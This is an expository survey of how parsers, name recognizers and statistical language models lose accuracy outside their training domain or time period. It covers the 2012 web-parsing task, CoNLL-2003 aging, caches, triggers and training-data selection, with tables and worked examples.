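In 2012 Google researchers organized a contest on parsing web text, which Petrov and McDonald describe in *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web*. Professional annotators had parsed about 2,000 to 4,000 sentences from each of five sources: e-mail, weblogs, newsgroups, business reviews and the question site Yahoo! Answers. The teams trained on about 30,000 parsed WSJ sentences and could also use large amounts of unannotated web text. They could check their progress on the parsed e-mail and weblogs but not train their final systems on them. The test consisted of the other three sources, and each team had to parse all three with a single system. Eleven institutions submitted 20 systems, of which eight produced phrase structures and 12 linked words to their grammatical heads.

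The organizers ran two baseline parsers trained only on WSJ. The table compares them with the two entries with the best average scores on web text, both from the team DCU-Paris13.

| Test text | Out-of-vocabulary rate (%) | Baseline F1 | Winner's F1 | Baseline LAS | Winner's LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 11.5 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Newsgroups | 23.1 | 78.1 | 84.3 | 81.6 | 85.4 |
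| Yahoo! Answers | 27.7 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| Reviews | 29.5 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 83.9 |

Petrov and McDonald describe the out-of-vocabulary rates as percentages of running words, but the figures are probably percentages of distinct words, because 11.5% would be very high for running text from the same newspaper. As in Plank's tagging tests, the rate predicted accuracy imperfectly. Reviews had more unknown words than Yahoo! Answers but were easier to parse. Petrov and McDonald attributed the low scores on Yahoo! Answers to its sentence structures, especially its questions and imperatives.

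Tagging accuracy also fell. The tagger used with one of the baseline parsers was right on 96.8% of WSJ words but only 90.2% of web words, so its error rate roughly tripled. The best submitted system reached about 93% on the web. Several teams reported that their parsers improved significantly when given correct tags instead of predicted ones. Petrov and McDonald expected social media to be even harder, citing 2011 papers on Twitter by Gimpel and colleagues and by Foster and colleagues. Plank's later results suggest that the difficulty depends on the tweets, because the same tagger, TnT, did about as well on one Twitter sample as on the 2012 web text but far worse on another.

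Higher accuracy on WSJ usually went with higher accuracy on the web, but the winning LAS entry is evidence that improving parsers on news was not the best way to parse the web. It had the best web average of the 12 entries, at 83.5, but ranked only seventh on WSJ. It beat the baseline by 4.7 points on the web and only 0.3 on WSJ. The entry that ranked first on WSJ, with 91.9, averaged 82.5 on the web.

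The top five systems in each track all combined several parsers, and combinations had also done well in the adaptation track of the 2007 CoNLL contest. Petrov and McDonald could not tell whether combining parsers helps specifically with domain shift or simply improves parsing in general. Some teams also corrected or standardized web-specific strings before parsing.

Part of the LAS loss came from errors in the reference parses, which the organizers had produced by running the annotators' phrase structures through a conversion program developed mainly on the Penn Treebank. Web writers often leave the "and" out of a list, and the program then labelled the items as appositions, phrases that rename one another, as in "my brother, the dentist". A parser trained directly on converted WSJ trees could therefore lose points for a correct analysis, while a phrase-structure parser whose output went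 through the same program would get credit for the same mistake. Petrov and McDonald called this "a spurious domain shift" and kept the errors in so that others could replicate the results.

### Which errors grew

F1 counts wrong phrase boundaries, and one wrong decision can produce several. In "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", a parser that attaches "in 1986" to "Applied" instead of "named" makes seven errors by this count. Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012) wrote a program that repairs a wrong tree one step at a time, moving, adding or deleting phrases, and groups the errors that each repair removes. In *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, they applied it to a parser with reranking and self-training, of the kind McClosky and colleagues had built.

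The parser scored 92.1 on WSJ, between 83.6 and 85.9 on the eight parsed Brown genres, 84.2 on weblogs and 81.2 on e-mail. The Brown scores are lower than the 87.8 that McClosky and colleagues had reported, perhaps because Kummerfeld and colleagues used the publicly released version. Nearly every type of error became more common outside the newspaper, but errors in coordination (deciding what an "and" or "or" joins) and in attaching whole clauses grew disproportionately. Both were especially common in humour. One humour sentence begins "She was a living doll and no mistake", where "and" doesn't join two similar phrases in the usual way.

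The internal structure of noun phrases was the main exception. The parser handled it about as well in Brown as in WSJ, but much worse on the web, largely because of web addresses and phone numbers, which the Penn Treebank does not contain. In e-mail, the parser also made many errors on single-word phrases, often expressions of time. In "I'm out ta here", it treated "ta" as a proper noun.

Some of these errors are easier to fix than others. Kummerfeld and colleagues thought suitable training data would solve the problem with web addresses, and a programmer could also write a rule to recognize them. Typing errors such as "in the next month or do" are much harder to fix because "do" is itself an English word.

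The parsers, however, kept producing analyses. All 13 that Kummerfeld and colleagues tested on WSJ covered more than 99.8% of its sentences, and the web scores show that such parsers still got most phrases right on unfamiliar text. A hand-written grammar can fail differently, by returning nothing when a rule is missing.

### Harder text, different annotation or domain shift

Domain shift may not explain all of these losses. The new text may be harder for any parser, or its annotators may have followed different conventions.

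Sentence length does not explain the losses outside the newspaper, although long sentences are usually harder to parse. In the material that Kummerfeld and colleagues used, WSJ sentences averaged 23.5 words, most of the fiction 16 or 17, and e-mail only 11.9, yet e-mail had the lowest score. Zhang and Wang's *Correlating Natural Language Parser Performance with Statistical Measures of the Text* compared parsers' accuracy with sentence length, the proportion of unknown words and the proportion of unfamiliar sequences of three part-of-speech tags. Accuracy was related to all three, more strongly for some parsers than for others. Sentence length depends only on the test text, while the other two measures also depend on the parser's training data. Their correlation with accuracy is therefore better evidence of a mismatch, though it does not show how much the mismatch lowers accuracy.

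Gildea's Brown-trained parser is a better control. *Parser evaluation across text types* points out that even Gildea's parser trained on both corpora did worse on Brown than on WSJ. This suggests that Brown is somewhat harder, although the combined training set contained nearly twice as many WSJ sentences as Brown sentences. The 2012 contest had no such control, because its rules barred teams from training on parsed web text. Its results therefore don't show how much of the winner's remaining seven-point F1 gap a web-trained parser would have closed.

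Differences in annotation are harder to rule out. The 2012 organizers used a revised version of the WSJ treebank because it followed the same standards as their web data, and its noun phrases differ significantly from those in the original. Biomedical corpora such as GENIA have their own conventions, and a parser that follows the Penn Treebank's will seem to make errors wherever the two disagree. Training a parser on the target domain does not solve this problem, because the parser learns the annotators' habits along with the language. Some of the 3.4 points in Gildea's comparison may have come from such habits.

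None of these tests included a hand-written grammar. Researchers did make that comparison for Dutch, with a parser called Alpino.

### The same gap in neural parsers

Neural networks later replaced the statistical models behind these parsers. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (2019), Fried, Kitaev and Klein tested whether the new parsers, which have many more parameters, depended more on their training text. They trained two older parsers and two neural ones on the same WSJ sentences and measured F1 on four corpora.

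| Parser | Type | WSJ | Brown | GENIA | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Non-neural | 90.1 | 84.6 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| BLLIP | Non-neural | 91.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| In-Order | Neural | 91.5 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| Chart | Neural | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |

BLLIP and In-Order are the fairest pair to compare because they were equally accurate on WSJ. In-Order did slightly better on GENIA and slightly worse on Brown and the web, so neither type had a clear advantage. The Chart parser was the most accurate on every corpus, but its error rate rose by the largest proportion outside WSJ. Dependence on WSJ was therefore not limited to the older statistical models.

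Fried and colleagues then added BERT, a neural network that had already learned from a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles without any parse trees. In-Order's score rose to 95.7 on WSJ and 89.3 on the web. It averaged 89.6 on the three test sets from the 2012 contest, six points above the winning entry. Error, measured as the distance from a perfect F1, fell by about half on both newspaper and web text, and by 38% on GENIA, whose subject matter is further from BERT's training text. The parser's error was still about two and a half times as high on the web as on WSJ.

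## Name recognition across genres and years

A name recognizer finds names in a text and labels each as a person, place or organization. It relies heavily on surface cues such as capital letters, which vary more between kinds of text than grammar does. Some recognizers lost far more accuracy outside newswire than parsers did. Researchers also measured the effect of time by testing recognizers on later issues of the publication that had supplied their training text.

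### How a recognizer decided

The recognizer gives every word a label, which places it at the beginning of a certain kind of name, inside one, or outside any name. In the 2000s many recognizers chose these labels with a conditional random field (CRF), a model that scores a whole sequence of labels at once:

P(labels | sentence) = exp(S) ÷ Z

S is the sum of the weights of the features that apply. A feature either links a cue to a label, as in "this word has a capital letter and belongs to an organization's name", or links two neighbouring labels. Z is the sum of exp(S) over every possible sequence of labels, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

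McCallum and Li, in *Early Results for Named Entity Recognition with Conditional Random Fields*, list typical cues: word lists, part-of-speech tags, capitalization patterns and short sequences of letters. These cues overlap, and McCallum and Li note that a conditional random field handles such overlap better than models such as hidden Markov models, which also have to assign probabilities to the words themselves.

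In an invented example, a CRF labels the company name "Norvane" as either "organization" or "not a name", ignoring the neighbouring labels. The score for "organization" starts at −4 because most words are not names. A capital letter adds 2, a following "Inc." adds 3, and a preceding "shares of" adds 1.

| Version of the sentence | Cues for "Norvane" | Score | Probability of "organization" |
|---|---|---|---|
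| News: "Shares of Norvane Inc. fell after Anna Reyes resigned." | Capital, "Inc.", "shares of" | 2 | 0.88 |
| E-mail: "Looks like Norvane is down again, Anna quit" | Capital | −2 | 0.12 |
| Speech transcript: "shares of norvane fell after anna reyes resigned" | "shares of" | −3 | 0.05 |
| Tweet: "anna r OUT at norvane!!" | None | −4 | 0.02 |

A list of company names would help in all four cases, but only if it included Norvane. The tweet is also misleading because its only capitalized word is not a name. A CRF trained on e-mail or tweets could learn to give more weight to other cues, such as "at" before the name, but training on edited news adds little weight to them because capitalization is so reliable there.

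### Hand-written and learned recognizers on business text

Recognizers with hand-written rules used many of the same cues. In *Extraction de noms propres à partir de textes variés*, Kosseim and Poibeau (2001) reported that rules developed for journalism were generally inadequate for texts without strict editing, such as e-mail. In *Extracting Personal Names from Email*, Minkov, Wang and Cohen (2005) built four corpora of e-mail-like text and found that a CRF and a hidden Markov model recognized personal names in them about equally well.

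Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007), in *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem*, tested three rule-based recognizers and two learned ones on text much closer to ordinary news. The learned systems had trained on news from the sixth Message Understanding Conference (MUC), one of a series of contests in which the best recognizers had reached an F1 of 96. The test texts were ten current-events stories like those in the contests, the 2003 annual reports that eight large companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and forty business stories from websites about the same companies. Licences prevented Vilain and colleagues from naming most of the systems, so they used the names of Disney heroines. Ariel was their own recognizer, which they had previously tuned to SEC filings.

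| System | Type | F1 on current events | F1 on business news | F1 on SEC filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocahontas | Rules | 94.3 | 80.1 | 61.1 |
| Belle | Rules | 68.5 | 73.5 | 36.4 |
| Ariel | Rules, tuned to filings | 90.4 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Jasmine | Hidden Markov model | 74.5 | 69.1 | 42.7 |
| Mulan | CRF | 84.9 | 69.2 | 52.6 |

The four systems without tuning all scored 32 or 33 points lower on filings than on current events, whether they used handwritten rules or had learned from data. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether learned systems were less brittle, and it shows no advantage for either approach. But the test was small, with five systems and ten news stories, and the builders of the commercial systems may have worked from other kinds of text. Tuning clearly helped Ariel on the filings, but its score fell 18 points from current events to business news, the largest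 such drop of the five systems.

Organizations, which are usually harder to recognize than people or places, made up 65% of the names in business news but only 29% in current events. This difference explains little of the CRF's nearly 16-point drop in overall F1. If the CRF had kept its current-events score for each kind of name, the change in mix would have lowered F1 by only about two points.

Missing cues explain more of the failures. A traditional newspaper usually gives a company's full name, with "Inc." or a similar word, at least once in a story. Many recognizers then make a second pass to find other mentions of the same name. The web stories often left out "Inc.", and Vilain and colleagues traced Ariel's rules and found that this omission contributed to 81% of the system's failures to find organization names. In the filings, companies often shortened their names to "the Corporation",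 where a journalist would have written "3M". Making these short forms optional in the scoring raised the CRF's F1 from 52.6 to 57.9, still far below its score on news. The filings were also up to 54 pages long, which gave the second pass more chances to repeat an early mistake.

### Newswire recognizers on tweets and other corpora

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, compared recognizers on a much wider range of text. For each corpus, they trained one version of each system on part of the same corpus and another on the newswire in OntoNotes, an annotated collection that covers several genres. The OntoNotes newswire training set contained 33,676 names. The results below are for CRFsuite, a plain CRF that uses each word's shape, prefixes and suffixes, along with the words up to two places away, but no outside name lists.

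| Test text | Names in its own training set | F1, trained on the same corpus | F1, trained on OntoNotes newswire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news (CoNLL-2003) | 20,061 | 84.8 | 47.4 |
| Broadcast conversation (OntoNotes) | 5,526 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Weblogs (OntoNotes) | 3,850 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| Telephone conversations (OntoNotes) | 856 | 43.3 | 53.8 |
| Tweets (MSM 2013) | 2,815 | 67.6 | 29.8 |
| Tweets (Ritter) | 816 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
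| Broadcast news (ACE) | 1,410 | 31.9 | 0.0 |

Genre alone does not account for this pattern. The newswire system lost 37 points on Reuters articles, which are also newswire, and less than two on broadcast conversation. The broadcast text came from the same project and period as the training text and followed the same annotation guidelines, while the Reuters corpus differed in period and guidelines. Part of the 37-point loss may therefore come from different rules about what counts as a name, similar to the annotation problem in the 2012 parsing contest. On weblogs and telephone conversations, the newswire system did better than a system trained on the matching genre, probably because its training data contained many more names.

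The score of zero has a simpler cause, the capitalization of names. OntoNotes newswire capitalizes them, but the ACE broadcast corpus puts them all in lower case. The Stanford recognizer, a more elaborate CRF, also scored zero when trained on newswire. Both recognizers could learn to find lower-case names, since they scored 31.9 and 41.6 after training on the ACE corpus itself.

Tweets were difficult for the newswire system, but systems trained on tweets scored low partly because few tweets had been annotated. Augenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with every training set cut to the size of the smallest, which had 321 names. CRFsuite then scored 37.8 on the Ritter tweets, a corpus published in 2011, and 37.1 on OntoNotes newswire. Newswire was still easier on average, with a score of 49.9 against 34.4 for tweets.

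### Unseen names and unfamiliar contexts

A recognizer may fail because a name is new to it or because the words around the name are unfamiliar. Augenstein and colleagues separated names that appeared in the training text in exactly the same form from those that did not. When CRFsuite was trained and tested on the same corpus, it found an average of 67% of the seen names but only 37% of the unseen ones across all the corpora. The share of unseen names ranged from 35% in one set of Reuters articles to 93% in the smallest Twitter corpus. Names also recurred less between Twitter corpora than between news corpora. OntoNotes newswire contained between 35% and 57% of the name mentions in three other news corpora, while no Twitter corpus contained more than 16% of the name mentions in another.

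Unseen names therefore help explain why some corpora are hard, but training on a different corpus reduced performance more on names the system had seen than on unseen ones.

| Test text | Seen names, same corpus | Seen names, OntoNotes newswire | Unseen names, same corpus | Unseen names, OntoNotes newswire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 91.8 | 48.6 | 81.0 | 54.3 |
| Tweets (MSM 2013) | 79.1 | 29.0 | 65.3 | 47.0 |
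| Average over all corpora | 75.0 | 51.5 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

These are F1 scores for CRFsuite, and the Stanford recognizer's averages show the same pattern. If a name already appeared in the training data, the extra errors must come from its context, its capitalization or the annotators' choice of label. The same name can also refer to different things. "England" is usually a place in political news but a team in a cricket report, and the Reuters corpus contains many cricket reports. In a small Usenet corpus, most seen names had a different label in training, and neither CRF labelled any of them correctly.

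The averages probably understate the difficulty of unseen names, because OntoNotes had far more training examples than most of the other corpora. The Reuters row is a fairer comparison, since both training sets were large. In that row, scores fell by 43 points for seen names and 27 for unseen ones. The comparison is still not exact, because changing the training corpus also changes which names count as seen.

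Rüd, Ciaramita and colleagues (2011), in *Piggyback*, used a search engine to supply missing context when recognizing names in web queries with a system trained on news. They searched for each word together with its neighbours and used similar contexts from the results.

### The same newspaper, years later

Cross-genre tests usually change the topic, style, editing and annotation guidelines at once. A test on earlier and later issues of one newspaper keeps the publication and guidelines the same, so any drop in performance is more likely to come from new names and events.

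Mota and Grishman (2008), in *Is this NE tagger getting old?*, took one sample from each of eight years of a corpus and trained and tested a name recognizer on different pairs of years. As the gap between the years grew, the samples became less similar and shared fewer names, and the recognizer's F1 fell. F1 correlated with the similarity and with the number of shared names. *How to keep up with Language Dynamics?*, an abstract for a talk on this research, reports that some samples from different years differed as much as texts on two different topics.

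The recognizer learned by co-training, which starts with a set of labelled names, called seeds, and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. Rules based on a name's spelling label some of the unlabelled examples, and the system uses these to learn rules based on context. The context rules then label more examples for learning spelling rules. Either the seeds or the unlabelled text could therefore become outdated.

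Mota and Grishman (2009), in *Updating a Name Tagger Using Contemporary Unlabeled Data*, varied the age of the seeds and the age of the unlabelled text separately. They divided the politics section of a Portuguese newspaper corpus into half-years from 1991 to 1998 and tested on the last half-year, with 1,150 seeds and about 41,000 unlabelled examples in each training set. The scores they plotted range from about 74 to 83, so even the longest gap lowered the score by less than ten points. New seeds with old unlabelled text helped slightly, but accuracy still fell as the text got older. When they used old seeds with unlabelled text from the test period, the decline almost disappeared. Adding more old text usually helped less than using a smaller amount of recent text.

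One test sentence mentioned "the messianism of the Peruvian Sendero Luminoso", the guerrilla group known in English as the Shining Path. The wording could describe a person, and the system trained on older text labelled the name as one. The unlabelled text from 1998 contained the phrases "leader of Sendero Luminoso" and "actions of Sendero Luminoso", and the system learned from them that the name referred to an organization. The name was not among the seeds in either case. The experiment covers only one recognizer and one section of a newspaper, but it suggests that developers could often keep a system current without annotating new text.

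### Recognizers trained on 1990s news and tested on 2020 news

The CoNLL-2003 corpus of Reuters articles has been a standard benchmark for English name recognition for two decades. Its test articles date almost entirely from 5–7 December 1996. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) collected Reuters articles from the same three days in 2020, matched the word count of the original test set, and labelled the names in the same style. To check that their labelling was consistent with the original, they also relabelled the 1996 articles, and their labels had an F1 of 95.5 against the original ones. They then tested more than 20 models trained on the original training set.

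| Model | Type | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | CRF | 88.3 | 76.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF | Neural | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| ELMo | Neural, pre-trained on unlabelled text | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Neural, pre-trained on unlabelled text | 92.7 | 93.3 |

The Stanford CRF scored almost 12 points lower on Reuters articles from 2020 than on those from 1996. RoBERTa did slightly better on the 2020 articles, so they were not harder for every system. When Augenstein and colleagues trained the Stanford recognizer on OntoNotes instead of Reuters news, its score on the 1996 test articles was about 34 points lower. A change of corpus, with its different guidelines and mix of articles, could therefore lower scores much more than a 24-year gap within one news agency.

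The 1996 and 2020 articles were not perfectly matched. About 30% of the 1996 articles list sports results, which makes their sentences much shorter on average, but Liu and Ritter found that leaving these articles out did not affect their findings. They also considered whether two decades of testing on the same articles had led researchers to choose models that happened to suit those articles. When they divided the original corpus into new training and test sets, most of the retrained models did better than before, which makes this unlikely.

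The age of the unlabelled text mattered for the pre-trained models, as it had for Mota and Grishman's much simpler system. ELMo had learned from unlabelled news, mostly from 2007 to 2011. After Liu and Ritter replaced that text with news from 2016 to 2019 and kept the same labelled names from the 1990s, the gap between ELMo's scores on the old and new articles shrank from 5.3 points to 1.3.

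## Language models tested on other kinds of text

Researchers need annotated text to score a parser or a name recognizer, but they can calculate a language model's perplexity (its effective number of choices for the next word) on any text. Annotators' habits therefore can't distort these tests, though perplexity does not measure how many words a speech recognizer would get wrong.

### Two news sources from the same years

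Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, trained a trigram model on 38 million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1987–1989 and tested it on unseen text from the same newspaper and on Associated Press wire stories from the same period.

| Measure | WSJ test text | AP test text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 105 | 206 |
| Out-of-vocabulary rate (%) | 2.2 | 3.9 |
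| Trigrams that the model already contained (%) | 60 | 50 |

Rosenfeld's *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (2000) cited this doubling as evidence that language models were brittle across domains. It describes the training text as Dow Jones newswire, but the original experiment used the newspaper.

AP stories were about as easy to predict as WSJ text when the model was trained on text from the same source. Rosenfeld's trigram model trained on 5 million words of AP text had a perplexity of 170 on the AP test, and one trained on 5 million words of the WSJ had a perplexity of 173 on the WSJ test. The AP model also did better on AP stories than the WSJ model trained on more than seven times as much text. All the models used the 20,000 most common words in the WSJ as their vocabulary, so the comparison is not perfectly balanced, but most of the doubling in perplexity must come from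 the mismatch between training and test text.

A mismatch can also arise within one organization. In *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition* (1991), Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues trained a trigram model on 1.2 million words of an insurance company's documents. Its perplexity was 91 and 53 on two held-out samples of those documents, but 262 on seven documents that people at the same company had dictated in a field trial. The dictated sample had only about 4,000 words, so the exact figure for it is uncertain.

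### Why the counts depend on their source

Rosenfeld notes that a third of the trigrams (three-word sequences) in new articles from the same source never occurred in the 38 million words of training text, and most of the others occurred only once. When a trigram is missing, the model falls back on the last word alone, and then on how common each candidate is overall. It had to do this more often with AP stories.

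A trigram model also treats small changes of wording as different contexts. Rosenfeld gives the example of "gold prices fell to" and "gold prices fell yesterday to". The same kinds of words can follow both, but the model uses only the previous two words, so it keeps separate counts for "fell to" and "yesterday to". If two news organizations differ only in where reporters put the day, these counts from one will be of little use for the other.

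More text from the same source would not have solved the problem. Rosenfeld cites an informal IBM estimate that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words and trigram models after a few billion. Researchers therefore tried adding text from the target domain or adapting the model to the document being processed.

### Combining old and new text

Linear interpolation averages the probabilities from several models:

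P(w | h) = λ₁P₁(w | h) + λ₂P₂(w | h) + …

Here w is the next word, h is the words before it, and the weights λ add up to 1. Developers choose the weights that give the lowest perplexity on a held-out sample, ideally from the target domain. Rosenfeld found that a few hundred words of held-out text per weight were enough. The mixture can't be worse than its best component on that sample, because that component could receive all the weight, but it can be worse on text unlike the sample.

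*Hub4 language modeling using domain interpolation and data* interpolated models of closely and loosely transcribed material from Hub4, a broadcast news task, with models of business news and telephone conversations. This reduced perplexity by 20% compared with a model trained only on Hub4 text, but reduced word error rate by only 1.8%.

Rosenfeld reports that for telephone conversations, adding 40 million words of Wall Street Journal text and even 140 million words of broadcast news improved results by only a few percentage points over a model trained on 2.5 million words of conversation. By some estimates, another million words of conversation would have helped more than 30 million words of other text.

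Count merging, a form of maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, combines the counts before calculating probabilities:

P(w | h) = (τ × old count of w after h + new count of w after h) ÷ (τ × old count of h + new count of h)

The old counts come from the source domain and the new ones from the target domain, after smoothing. If τ is 0.2, five old occurrences count as much as one new one. Suppose a context occurred 1,000 times in the old text. If it occurred 10 times in the new text, the old text supplies 200 of the 210 weighted occurrences. If it occurred 1,000 times in the new text, the old text supplies only 200 of 1,200. The model thus relies more on the new text for contexts that occur more often in it.

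*Language model adaptation with MAP estimation and the perceptron algorithm* (Bacchiani, Roark and Saraclar, 2004) describes a successful use of this method. AT&T researchers had trained a voicemail recognizer on about 100 hours of messages to their colleagues, and wanted it to transcribe customer care agents' messages about network failures. The agents' messages were full of acronyms and ticket numbers that were rare in the training messages. Merging in counts from 17 hours of the agents' transcribed messages reduced WER from 28.0% to 20.3%. Both sets of messages came from the same type of voicemail system, so the acoustic model already suited the new domain, and much of the original error must have come from the language model.

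That result doesn't show how much the old messages contributed, because the comparison did not include a model trained on the 17 hours alone. *Domain Adaptation with Clustered Language Models* (1997) made this kind of comparison for two other adaptation methods, which gave relative WER reductions of less than 11% over models built from scratch on the target data.

### Cache models

People often repeat a word soon after using it, even if the word is rare overall. Kuhn (1988), in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, proposed raising the probabilities of recent words, and kept a store of up to 200 for each part of speech. In early tests, giving this store a weight of 0.2 made the average noun 2.3 times as probable as it was without the store, but a weight of 0.9 made it less probable. Kuhn and de Mori (1990), in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*,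 called the store a cache, after computer cache memory.

Jelinek and colleagues interpolated a cache with an ordinary, static trigram model:

P(w | h) = λ × P_cache(w | h) + (1 − λ) × P_static(w | h)

The cache probability was itself a weighted average of three frequencies. In the recognition tests, the word's frequency in the cache had a weight of 0.4, its frequency after the previous word 0.5, and its frequency after the previous two words 0.1. The cache as a whole had a weight λ of 0.2.

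Suppose, with invented probabilities, that someone is dictating a letter about subsidence. The static model gives "subsidence" a probability of 0.00002 and the similar-sounding "subsidies" 0.0001. If the sound favours "subsidence" by 3 to 1, the recognizer still chooses "subsidies", because the language model favours it by 5 to 1. The speaker corrects the mistake and carries on. After 400 words, the cache contains "subsidence" four times, though never after the words that now precede it. Its probability is

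0.2 × 0.4 × (4 ÷ 400) + 0.8 × 0.00002 = 0.000816

The rare word is now about 41 times as probable as before. The probability of "subsidies", which is not in the cache, falls to 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008. The language model now assigns the right word about 10 times the probability of "subsidies", before the recognizer uses any information from the sound.

The cache reduced perplexity by 8% and 18% on the two samples of filed insurance documents and by 23% on the dictated ones, where the static model had done worst. In a separate test with 14 memos and e-mails, it reduced recognition errors by about 5% in the first 300 words of a document and by 24% after 500 words. The cache needs text from the new document before it can help, so short messages benefit least. The researchers updated the cache with corrected text, which requires the user to fix every error.

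Clarkson and Robinson (1997), in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, gave each word in the cache less weight the longer ago it had appeared. This reduced perplexity on the British National Corpus by 14%, slightly more than an ordinary cache of the best size did.

### Triggers and topics

A cache raises the probability only of words that have already occurred, while a trigger pair lets one word raise the probability of another, as when "Cuban" makes "Havana" more likely later in a document. Rosenfeld chose pairs by how much information the first word gave about the second, and found that for 68% of words the best trigger was the word itself.

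Rosenfeld combined the triggers with n-grams in a maximum entropy model, which has the same exponential form as the conditional random fields in name recognizers:

P(w | h) = exp(sum of λᵢfᵢ(h, w)) ÷ Z(h)

For a trigger pair, the feature f is 1 if the trigger has occurred in the document and w is the triggered word, and 0 otherwise. Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights until each feature is, on average, as common under the model as in the training text. Many distributions meet that condition, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the chosen features. Rosenfeld reports in *A Hybrid Approach to Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling* (1994) that training the largest model took three weeks on 10 to 25 workstations.

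With caches and the static trigram model added, perplexity fell from 105 to 71 on the WSJ and from 206 to 130 on AP stories. Even after adaptation, the AP score was worse than the unadapted WSJ score. The caches helped more on AP than on the WSJ, but the maximum entropy model helped slightly less, since its triggers are also statistics of the training text and can go out of date with it. Rosenfeld suggested that "ceasefire" might be a good trigger for "Iraq" in 1991 but for "Sarajevo" in 1995.

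Topic mixtures divide the training text into groups of similar documents and train a model on each. Clarkson and Robinson took a weighted average of the models' probabilities for each word and regularly adjusted the weights to fit the text so far. A mixture of models for 50 automatically formed groups and a model of the whole corpus reduced perplexity by 24%. Combining a 30-group mixture with a decaying cache reduced it by 30%.

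Iyer and Ostendorf (1996), in *Modeling Long Distance Dependence in Language*, instead averaged over whole sentences:

P(sentence) = sum over topics k of λₖ × product of Pₖ(each word | the words before it)

Each term uses one topic's model for the whole sentence, so a sentence whose words all suit one topic scores higher than one that mixes words from several topics.

### Why recognition improved less than perplexity

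Rosenfeld measured both perplexity and word error rate (WER), as did Iyer and Ostendorf. The adapted models in the table, which are all the ones with caches, had access to correct transcripts of earlier sentences.

| Method and test text | Perplexity | Change (%) | WER (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and caches, WSJ | 105 → 71 | −32 | 19.9 → 17.1 | −14 |
| Triggers and caches, AP | 206 → 130 | −37 | 22.1 → 19.8 | −10 |
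| Topic mixture, business news | 210 → 175 | −17 | 11.5 → 11.0 | −4 |
| Topic mixture and caches, business news | 210 → 145 | −31 | 11.5 → 10.8 | −6 |

Rosenfeld mentions a rule of thumb that the error rate changes by about the square root of the change in perplexity. On AP, perplexity fell to 63% of its old value, so errors should have fallen to about 79% of theirs, but they fell only to 90%.

In the first two rows, the unadapted model's perplexity was twice as high on AP as on the WSJ, but its WER was only about two points higher. The comparison is rough because the speakers and sentences differed, but it suggests that the change of text affected recognition much less than it affected perplexity.

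Lower perplexity does not always reduce word error rate (WER), partly because perplexity ignores how words sound. If a speaker clearly says "Sarajevo" and no other word sounds like it, giving the word a higher probability lowers perplexity without changing the recognizer's output. Perplexity also depends only on the probabilities of the words in the test text. A model may give far too much probability to a few wrong alternatives with almost no effect on its perplexity, yet the recognizer may output those words by mistake. Rosenfeld found that the interpolation weights with the lowest perplexity did not always give the lowest WER, and later adjusted the weights by testing recognition directly.

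Perplexity tests of caches also usually assume that the words in the cache are correct. If the person dictating the letter about subsidence never corrects the recognizer, the cache may contain "subsidies" four times after 400 words. The language model then favors the wrong word by 55 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and the sound, which favors the correct word by only 3 to 1, is even less likely to outweigh it. Niesler and Willett (2002), in *Unsupervised Language Model Adaptation for Lecture Speech Transcription*, listed this problem as "error reinforcement".

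Clarkson and Robinson simulated recognition errors by replacing some of the earlier text with random words. The cache lowered perplexity only when at most 30% of the words were wrong, while topic mixtures still helped at error rates just below 50%. A real recognizer may repeat the same mistake, which could do more harm than scattered random words. In Rosenfeld's WSJ test, where about one word in five was wrong, adapting the language model to the recognizer's own output still reduced errors by 10%, compared with 14% when earlier sentences were corrected.

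Perplexity is good evidence that a model and a text don't match, especially when researchers compare two models with the same vocabulary on the same text, but it is a weak predictor of how much worse a recognizer will perform for its users.

### Selecting training text

By 2010 developers had billions of words of general text, and adding all of it could make a model less suitable for a narrow domain. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, looked for the sentences most like the target. They trained one model on target text I and another on a sample of the general collection N, and gave each sentence s in N the score

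H_I(s) − H_N(s)

H is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits the model needs to predict each word. The method keeps sentences with scores below a threshold, which developers choose by testing on held-out target text.

The score follows from Bayes's theorem. If N contains some sentences from the target domain, the probability that s is one of them is proportional to P(s | I) ÷ P(s | N). Taking the logarithm, dividing by the number of words and reversing the sign gives the difference above. Without the division by length, the method favours very short sentences, and Moore and Lewis found this version no better than random selection.

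Subtracting the general score matters because some sentences are easy to predict in any domain. Suppose a commonplace sentence needs 5 bits per word under both models, while a sentence typical of parliamentary debate needs 6 under the parliamentary model and 9 under the general one. Ranking by the parliamentary model alone would put the commonplace sentence first. Subtracting the general score gives 0 for the commonplace sentence and −3 for the parliamentary one, so the parliamentary sentence ranks first.

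Moore and Lewis used European Parliament proceedings as the target and 3.4 billion words of news as the general collection.

| Selection from the news collection | Share used | Perplexity on Parliament text |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 135 |
| Lowest cross-entropy under the Parliament model | 36% | 124 |
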